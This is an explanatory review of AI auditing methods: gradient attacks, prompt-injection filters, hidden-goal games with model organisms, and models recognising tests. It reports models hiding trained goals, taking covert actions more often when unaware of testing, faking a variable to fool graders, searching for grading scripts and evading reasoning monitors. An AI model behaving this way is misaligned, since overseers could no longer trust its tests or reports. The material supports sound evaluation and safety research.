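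To show that gradients find failures other methods can't, researchers would need a behaviour that gradients brought out after skilled people and strong black-box searches had tried and given up. None of the comparisons above includes such a case. Nasr and colleagues' 29 shared scenarios could not have included one, because people succeeded in all of them. One result from Zou and colleagues suggests that gradients and people work well together. When their strings failed to get a request past GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording it, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

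Using gradients to refine inputs found without them doesn't always help. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) studied phrases that trick an automated grader into ranking a text more highly. The researchers found such phrases with a gradient-free search, then tried to improve them with gradients. In two of four tests the average rank hardly changed, and in the other two it worsened from about 1, the best possible, to 2.4 and 3.6.

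Gradients may not help a tester find even a backdoor like the earlier three-token example. A gradient estimates the effect of changing each token separately. If one or two of the three tokens have no effect without the rest, the gradient won't point toward the trigger from any input the tester is likely to try. Real networks are probably not that clear-cut, and part of a trigger may have a small effect that a gradient search can follow. Whether it does depends on the backdoor, so access to gradients doesn't guarantee that the tester will find the trigger.

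### What passing or failing means for a model behind an API

If a model resists a tester who has gradients and also tries everything a black-box tester would try, that is better evidence of safety than if it had resisted the black-box tester alone. Security researchers have similarly long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, because a defence that survives under that assumption doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, which may not last.

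The reasoning fails if the tester uses only gradients. A model can resist a gradient search and still fail on an ordinary role-play prompt. The gradient search may also be a poor one. *Claudini* reports tests of gradient methods on an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI. With the same access and computing budget, the best older method succeeded 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. An auditor who ran the older method would have missed a large share of the failures. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

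Activation-space tests also require a compromise on how much the tester can change the activations. If the tester allows only small changes, a pass covers only inputs that put the model in states close to those tested. Changes large enough to cover everything a text could do will also include states that no text could produce, and every model will probably fail.

A failure that a tester finds only by changing activations may not matter for a model that the public can reach only through an API, because customers can send text but can't set activations. It could matter if the weights leaked or the developer published them. Even then, it might add little to the danger, because someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which may well be easier. The failure is mainly useful as a warning that some text could have a similar effect.

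Anyone who learns a piece of text found with gradients can type it in. But a customer without the gradients would have to find it by luck, get it from someone who had them, or build it on another model and hope it transfers. Hong and colleagues treat white-box attacks as "distinct deployment threats", not just stronger versions of public prompting. By that reasoning, a 90% success rate with gradients doesn't mean customers will succeed 90% of the time.

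A reasonable argument for giving auditors more access than attackers have is that it could make up for their lack of time. An auditor may have a few weeks before release, while attackers will have months and far greater numbers. The argument would be stronger if gradients clearly sped up the search. They do for image models, but for language models an auditor might gain as much from more people and a larger query budget.

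### Testing the filters separately

If attacks on a product with filters succeed 10% of the time, the filters might be stopping 90% of them while the model complies with the rest, or the filters might be stopping none while the model refuses 90%. In the first case, every attack would succeed if someone found a way round the filters.

Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on agents with and without filters against prompt injection. The search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a customer usually couldn't see. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

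| Filter | Attacks that succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeed, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With GPT-5 Mini, all the resistance in the PromptGuard row seems to come from the model, since removing the filter makes no difference. A tester who saw only the complete product would have had no way to know that. PIGuard blocked the most attacks, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. (The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that the filter made impossible, so its 81% doesn't show that the filter made GPT-5 Mini less safe.)

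None of this required gradients. The testers only had to be able to switch the filters on and off. Charnock and colleagues suggest estimating how much protection filters give by querying a helpful-only model and disabling the filters. If a helpful-only model gives no harmful answers with its filters on, the filters are blocking them, at least for the attacks tried. If the ordinary model gives none with its filters off, the model itself is withholding them.

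Gradients are easier to get for a filter than for the model behind it. PromptGuard has only 86 million weights, and OpenAI has published the weights of the 20-billion-weight filter attacked in the *Claudini* tests. The 80% success rate in those tests means that the filter passed 32 of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A product using the filter might not have answered them, because its main model would receive the same text, including a string tuned to fool the filter, and might refuse or fail to make sense of it. Testing a filter alone can therefore overstate how vulnerable the whole product is, though it can also reveal a weak filter that a test of only the whole product could miss.

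Developers have a reason to be careful about letting evaluators examine safety classifiers. Charnock and colleagues warn that this access shows evaluators where the classifiers are weak and how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Any customer could use a way past the classifiers, unlike a failure in activation space.

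## Does finding a hidden goal require reading activations?

A hidden goal is harder to spot than an openly harmful answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because each answer the goal influences may look harmless and the auditor has to work out what connects them. Reading activations might help if the model represents the goal internally but never mentions it. In experiments so far, however, tools that read activations have seldom done better than good prompting. In the best-known success, the teams that found the goal also had the model's training data, which may have mattered more than the activations.

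Nearly all of these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. The researchers can then check whether an auditor's answer is right, which is much harder with a flaw that arose by accident.

### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect whether the model represents some property. Suppose an auditor wants to detect flattery in a model whose activations consist of two numbers. The auditor records the activations for two flattering replies and two plain ones.

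| Reply | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (4, 1) | 15 |
| Flattering | (6, 3) | 21 |
| Plain | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Plain | (1, 4) | 0 |

The activations for the flattering replies average (5, 2), and those for the plain replies average (1, 3). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives (4, −1), so the probe scores a reply by multiplying its first number by 4 and subtracting its second. The flattering replies score 18 on average and the plain ones 1, and the auditor sets the threshold halfway between, at 9.5. A new reply with an activation of (4, 4) scores 12, so the probe flags it.

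Real activations have thousands of numbers, and there are better ways to choose the multipliers, but most probes compute a weighted sum like this one. If the probe works on new replies, the activations contain something that separates the flattering replies from the plain ones, though it might be length if the flattering replies were longer. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test that, the auditor would have to shift the activations in the probe's direction and see whether the model became more flattering. A probe can also miss examples unlike the ones it was trained on, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detector did with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

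Probes are hard to use for finding hidden goals mainly because auditors need labelled examples to train them, so they must already suspect the goal. A probe trained to detect flattery won't reveal that a model secretly favours Russia.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items features. During training, the autoencoder learns the list by making this quantity as small as it can:

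‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *x* is the activation, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is its strength, which can't be negative. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second part adds a penalty of λ times the total strength of the features. Suppose the list contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reproduce it exactly, but the total strength is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favors 5C. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then read the texts on which feature C is strongest and name the feature.

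An auditor who browses the features might find a goal that nobody suspected. But the features' names are guesses, and the list may not include a feature for the goal. An active feature also shows only that the model represents a concept. A feature for Russia will probably be active whenever a user asks about Russia, whether or not the model favours Russia.

### The hidden-objectives game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams tried to find a goal that other researchers had trained into Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained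 it to exploit 47 of them.

The researchers tested the trained model on the other five errors and on new ones they introduced only at this stage, and it exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Since the 52 behaviours had nothing else in common, this is good evidence that the model had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. At first it readily revealed this goal, so the researchers also trained it never to do so.

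The teams knew none of this. They investigated freely for a while, and then the researchers told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams answered correctly.

Most of the methods that Anthropic lists didn't involve activations. The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its odd replies. They asked it to rate its personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they started a secret scratchpad for it, the model sometimes wrote about taking care not to mention reward models. Some teams, including the best-performing one, also used sparse autoencoders, which do require activations. A researcher on that team gave the model prompts describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours,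 searched through the active features, and within 90 minutes found training documents about the invented errors.

The winning teams' breakthrough was finding those documents. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for all its information about reward-model biases. The model would answer that question even though it did not reveal its goal, so teams with only query access could have asked it too, if they had known to.

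### Activations or training data?

The team that failed was also the only one without the training data. Access to the model varied between teams too, but even if the failing team had only an API, the missing data could explain its failure, so the result doesn't show that it needed activations. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was going to fail whatever its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial and advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

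The researchers were at first astonished by how well the sparse autoencoder worked, because it seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then tried a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence about concerning behaviours as the query, the search found the documents equally well without using any activations from the audited model. The autoencoder may have succeeded only because the documents and the query were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

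Another of their tests is more favourable to the autoencoder. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette and wants to know why. A semantic search for the omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model biases, and the researchers established, by switching these on and off, that they were causing the model to add chocolate. This is stronger evidence than a probe's score, since it shows what the model was using. However, the researchers already knew which features to look for by then.

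To separate the value of activations from the value of data, a game would need teams with neither, teams with only activations, teams with only data, and teams with both. The semantic search suggests that teams with only data would have done well. The omelette test suggests that teams with only activations could have found a useful lead, although they would have needed other text to work out what each feature meant.

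### Black-box and white-box tools for the same agent

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Other researchers had already tried agents on the model from the 2025 game, but a single model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, while others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

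Each behaviour had four models, two that learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained one model in each pair to imitate answers that hid the behaviour. They trained the other on similar answers but also penalised it for confessing, which made it harder to audit.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

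Three of the tools change how text reaches the model: prefilling, text completion and user sampling. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent sees all the results.

| Extra tool | White-box? | Success rate |
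|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The four other white-box tools all did worse overall than the scaffolded ones. They were a sparse autoencoder, another kind of steering, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer into scores for the next token), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations).

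White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On those models, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same secrecy training, and on models with the stronger secrecy training they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on average. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

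These figures compare particular tools, and the white-box ones were at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder tool returned features from 50 generic prompts that the agent couldn't change. With a scaffolded tool, the agent could suggest a subject and get 100 responses. This difference probably matters a lot for a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the models that flatter Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version with milder secrecy training and 14 of 16 on the other, because the models, writing as the user, invented users who worked at Anthropic.

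The three best tools also require more than ordinary chat access. Sheshadri and colleagues compare only the agent's basic chat tools to what most APIs provide. An auditor who wants to prefill answers or remove the chat format needs an interface that allows it, but the interface doesn't need to return activations.

White-box tools did sometimes help the agent find a behaviour it would otherwise have missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it also did so in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

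In many other runs, the agent had good evidence but used it poorly. The autoencoder's features for a model that cheats on programming tests pointed to competitive programming, yet the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. It also neglected a black-box tool, never using unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how well a tool performs on its own is a poor guide to how much it helps an auditor. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the same evidence.

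### When the model won't explain itself

A white-box tool can seem useful only because nobody has asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy based on up to four of ten details, such as whether logging is on. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give confident explanations that cited irrelevant details.

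The auditor, again an AI agent, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence, the gain in accuracy from a white-box tool is at most

√(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information (in natural-log units) that the tool's output adds about a decision beyond what the auditor already has, including the model's explanation. If *I* is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives away the rule, *I* is zero and there is nothing to gain.

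| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Models that explain correctly | Models that don't explain | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching worked best. Like the plain gradients in the table, it scores how much each detail contributed to a decision. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which details were in the prompt, while the gradient methods also reflected whether the rule used those details. In this experiment, white-box access improved results by a few points, but only when the auditor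 used gradients.

The gap also depended on how many decisions the auditor saw. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the explanations were missing or false, so gradients partly made up for a shortage of queries. A simple program did nearly as well without any internal access. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions, scoring 78.5% on the models that explained falsely. That assumption was correct, which gave the program a large hint that a real auditor wouldn't have.

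In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an agent audit 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Here too, the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the better the agent did with black-box access alone (a correlation of 0.79). Adding any of the three white-box tools they tried helped with the racial bias, but one of them, steering towards honesty, lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5.

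### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Model organisms may make white-box tools look better than they would on a flaw that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which could make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. In the 2025 game, the training data also included documents that explained what was wrong with the model. If a model picked up a goal by trial and error during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents for auditors to find.

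The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how much the tools reveal, but not in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models with harmless quirks from an earlier project. The logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge. But in Wang and colleagues' own models with a gender bias, a similar tool revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality. Researchers therefore can't correct for the artificiality of model organisms just by marking white-box results up or down.

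A better test uses flaws that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours that ordinary models showed on realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused the behaviours. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

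Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) than with the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

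Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tool had worked on model organisms. A planted flaw often shows up as an active concept that nothing in the prompt refers to, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the word "max". The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output made the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

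This is the best evidence here that results from model organisms may not carry over, but it is less conclusive about hidden goals. The experiment covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, which a black-box auditor is best placed to investigate. A hidden goal might be out of place the way a planted quirk is. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and other changes to the model's internals, because these come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't count against the kind of test that linked reward-model features to the chocolate in the omelette.

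Models trained or prompted to deceive auditors can mislead both black-box and white-box methods. Even when the model is honest, an auditor outside an auditing game has no known answer to check findings against, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that people most need interpretability tools for questions that nothing else can check. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature should probably treat it as a lead and test it both by writing prompts that ought to bring out the suspected goal and by switching the feature off to see whether the behaviour changes. An API is enough for the first test, but the second requires someone to run the model with altered activations.

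## How can a model that recognises tests be evaluated?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It weakens behavioural evidence because a model that acts well in a test might act differently when it treats the situation as real. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, since the model may recognise those too. It might underperform on purpose in tests of ability, or be more honest or obedient than usual in tests of conduct.

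Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) prompted 12 models to distinguish evaluations from real use, with material from 13 benchmarks. They scored above 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. Models mention this recognition unprompted much less often. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

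*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### What Apollo Research and AVERI ask for

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written in May with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box testing can no longer support strong claims about deception. It asks companies to give outside evaluators at least:

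- the raw chain of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than a summary of it;
- permission to fine-tune the model;
- versions of the model with reduced safeguards;
- the model's activations.

If a company steers its own model to make it less aware of tests, Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to get a "steerable endpoint", an interface that lets them do the same. More generally, they want outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

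These requests differ a lot in how deep they go:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test | Queries | Black-box |
| Replay real conversations with a new model | Queries and conversation records | Black-box, plus outside-the-box if the records are private |
| Read the model's reasoning | Raw chain of thought | Grey-box |
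| Edit the reasoning and let the model continue | Control over the chain of thought | Grey-box |
| Look for awareness in the scores for possible next tokens | Logits | Grey-box |
| Detect awareness in activations | Activations | De facto white-box |
| Reduce awareness by steering | Changes to activations during a run | De facto white-box |

Only the last two of these methods require computations on activations, so "white-box" in the paper's title is a loose label for much of what Apollo and AVERI want. *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri) proposes the method that uses logits.

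They also write that evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results of black-box tests. The assumption is a reasonable precaution when testing for deception, but the experiments they cite don't show that it is true.

### Editing o3's reasoning

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo and OpenAI's joint project on o3, an OpenAI model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. A reasoning model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a researcher who can edit the chain of thought can see how the model acts after different reasoning.

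*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove or add mentions of a test. Apollo Research reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed these mentions. When they inserted passages mentioning a test, taken from o3's other transcripts, into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

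Removing the mentions brought the rate almost exactly to that of the reasoning that had never contained any, but inserting them closed only about half of the gap. Hobbhahn says the researchers don't fully know why the effect is partial. One of his guesses is that deleting the visible text leaves some of the underlying awareness in place.

How badly this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises it. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, the tester will measure

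*a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

If o3 misbehaves in 13.2% of the tests it recognises and 24.5% of those it doesn't, a tester would measure an overall rate of 22.2% if it recognised a fifth of the tests and 15.5% if it recognised four fifths. Both figures understate how often o3 would misbehave in real use if it almost never mistakes real use for a test, but the tester would still see a serious problem from either figure. Test recognition would distort the results much more for a model that misbehaved only when it was highly confident that it wasn't being tested.

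The experiment required raw reasoning and the ability to edit it, but no activations. An ordinary API usually offers neither.

### Awareness that the model doesn't write down

In automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview, another AI system put the model through invented scenarios. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports unverbalised awareness of being tested in 6.5% of the model's turns and verbalised awareness in 0.8%.

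Anthropic first used a language model to remove transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. A grader then checked whether each remaining response mentioned an evaluation. To detect awareness that the response didn't mention, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that summarises activations in words. It read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before each response begins, because the model often stores information there about what it will write. If the summary was something like "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation", the grader counted the turn as showing awareness.

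By this method, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some awareness, mostly unverbalised. Because there were more ambiguous turns than aware ones, the 6.5% figure could be much too high or much too low. It would also have been higher if Anthropic had counted conversations instead of turns, since only 71.3% of conversations were free of unverbalised awareness.

To check for false alarms, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, its programming tool. It flagged unverbalised awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This suggests that the verbaliser doesn't report such awareness indiscriminately, but coding sessions are much less dramatic than audit scenarios, and Anthropic accepts that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real situations with high stakes.

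Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results. Heidari and colleagues had similar trouble with probes in six open-weight models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7 at the best layer, but hardly predicted when a model would mention a test. In most of the models, the correlation with such mentions was no better than for a random direction. The models may recognise many tests without mentioning them, or the probes may partly detect something else, such as the style of benchmark questions.

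Unverbalised awareness of being tested does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic found especially high rates of this awareness in some of its scenarios, including those in which the model faced being shut down, but saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in them.

### How far testers can rely on the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought is the easiest way to look for test awareness, but it works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that when the model misbehaves, its reasoning contains less incriminating information.

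OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and says Astra is less likely overall to break safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo still found visible awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. An evaluator with the raw chain of thought can therefore learn a lot from finding a mention of a test, but less than before from finding none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on awareness and the limits of monitoring.

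An example from Claude Mythos Preview's training shows what a model's written reasoning can leave out. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable called No_macro_used, set to "True". Its text never mentioned a grader, but the activation verbaliser's summaries included "signal to potential checkers". Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader caused the behaviour. Someone who read only the code would already have been suspicious, though.

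A model's actions can also reveal test awareness directly. Hobbhahn describes an experimental OpenAI model that regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from its actions alone, so complete records of an agent's actions may now be more useful to evaluators. Hobbhahn worries more broadly that any attempt to reduce awareness might only make it less visible. In the o3 project, researchers removed examples mentioning tests from an early stage of training, but awareness still rose.

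### Does steering reduce awareness or just refusals?

If testers can't reliably detect a model's awareness that it is being tested, they could try to suppress it. Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. As with the flattery probe, it found a direction by comparing the model's activations for contrasting prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and a similar one in which it doesn't. It then steered the model away from that direction during the audits.

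The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its cooperation with people trying to misuse it increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. For comparison, Anthropic also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, which had smaller effects or no clear effect.

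Steering with irrelevant directions shows that disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce the whole effect, but the awareness direction could still overlap with whatever makes the model refuse. If it does, steering could make the model more willing to cooperate with misuse without changing its beliefs about being in a test.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the neurons (single numbers within a layer's activations) whose values differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed each one at its average value in the rest of the reasoning. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests.

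To separate the two effects, they repeated the intervention but left the model's push towards refusal unchanged. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and *r* is a direction of length 1 associated with refusal, the second version makes only the change

Δ − (Δ · *r*)*r*

Suppose a layer's output has two numbers and refusal corresponds to the first. An intervention that would have changed the output by (−3, −2) now changes it by (0, −2). Mentions of tests stayed rare, but many of the refusals came back. Feng and colleagues used the difference to divide up the original fall in refusals:

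| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The intervention directly weakens the push towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Unverbalised awareness falls, or something else changes internally | 39–47% |

The smallest share is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even when the model wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway, fixing the values of 30,000 neurons reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to 30,000 randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

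On this evidence, a tester who steers a model and sees fewer refusals shouldn't attribute the whole change to lower awareness. Half of the change isn't necessarily an artefact, though. The neurons might push towards refusal because the model has recognised a test, and that push would then be part of what the tester wants to remove. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it covers one model.

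The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the o3 experiment, which changed text instead of activations and measured covert actions instead of refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can hide bad conduct, even though it required less access to the model.

Reducing all kinds of test awareness may be the wrong aim. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) distinguishes cases where Qwen3-32B reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasons that the user is testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Steering that removed both kinds of reasoning could make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on which kind had been more common.

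A steerable endpoint would therefore be of limited use if it offered only one setting made by the company. Evaluators would need to supply their own steering directions, including irrelevant ones for comparison. Ideally, they would also hold refusal constant, as Feng and colleagues did.

### Tests that resemble real use

Testers can also try to make their tests harder to recognise, which usually needs no special access. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios that tempt AI agents to misbehave, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

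Testers can use a model's activations to find which tests need improving. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a probe to Llama 3.3 70B's activations on four sets of deception tests. The probe classed 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, but 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. An evaluator could use a probe on an open-weight model to improve tests and then run them on a closed model, though the two models might recognise tests by different cues.

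Realistic test scenarios take a lot of work to build, and a model may still treat an accurate one as fake. Hobbhahn recalls a scenario about a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini that the model rejected because it assumed the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to fit that false assumption.

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The researchers used these replies to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then compared the estimates with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.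 The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had its usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, for which it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently.

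Replaying past conversations is a serious alternative to deeper access for finding misbehaviour that occurs in ordinary use. Outsiders can try it with queries and public conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection, gave weaker but still useful predictions. The method is less suited to the risks that concern Apollo and AVERI. By the rule of three, excluding a failure rate above 0.003% takes about 100,000 replies without a failure, and even those would reveal little about an agent with unusual powers in a situation that no past user has created. The method also replays only one reply at a time, while a covert plan might unfold over many.

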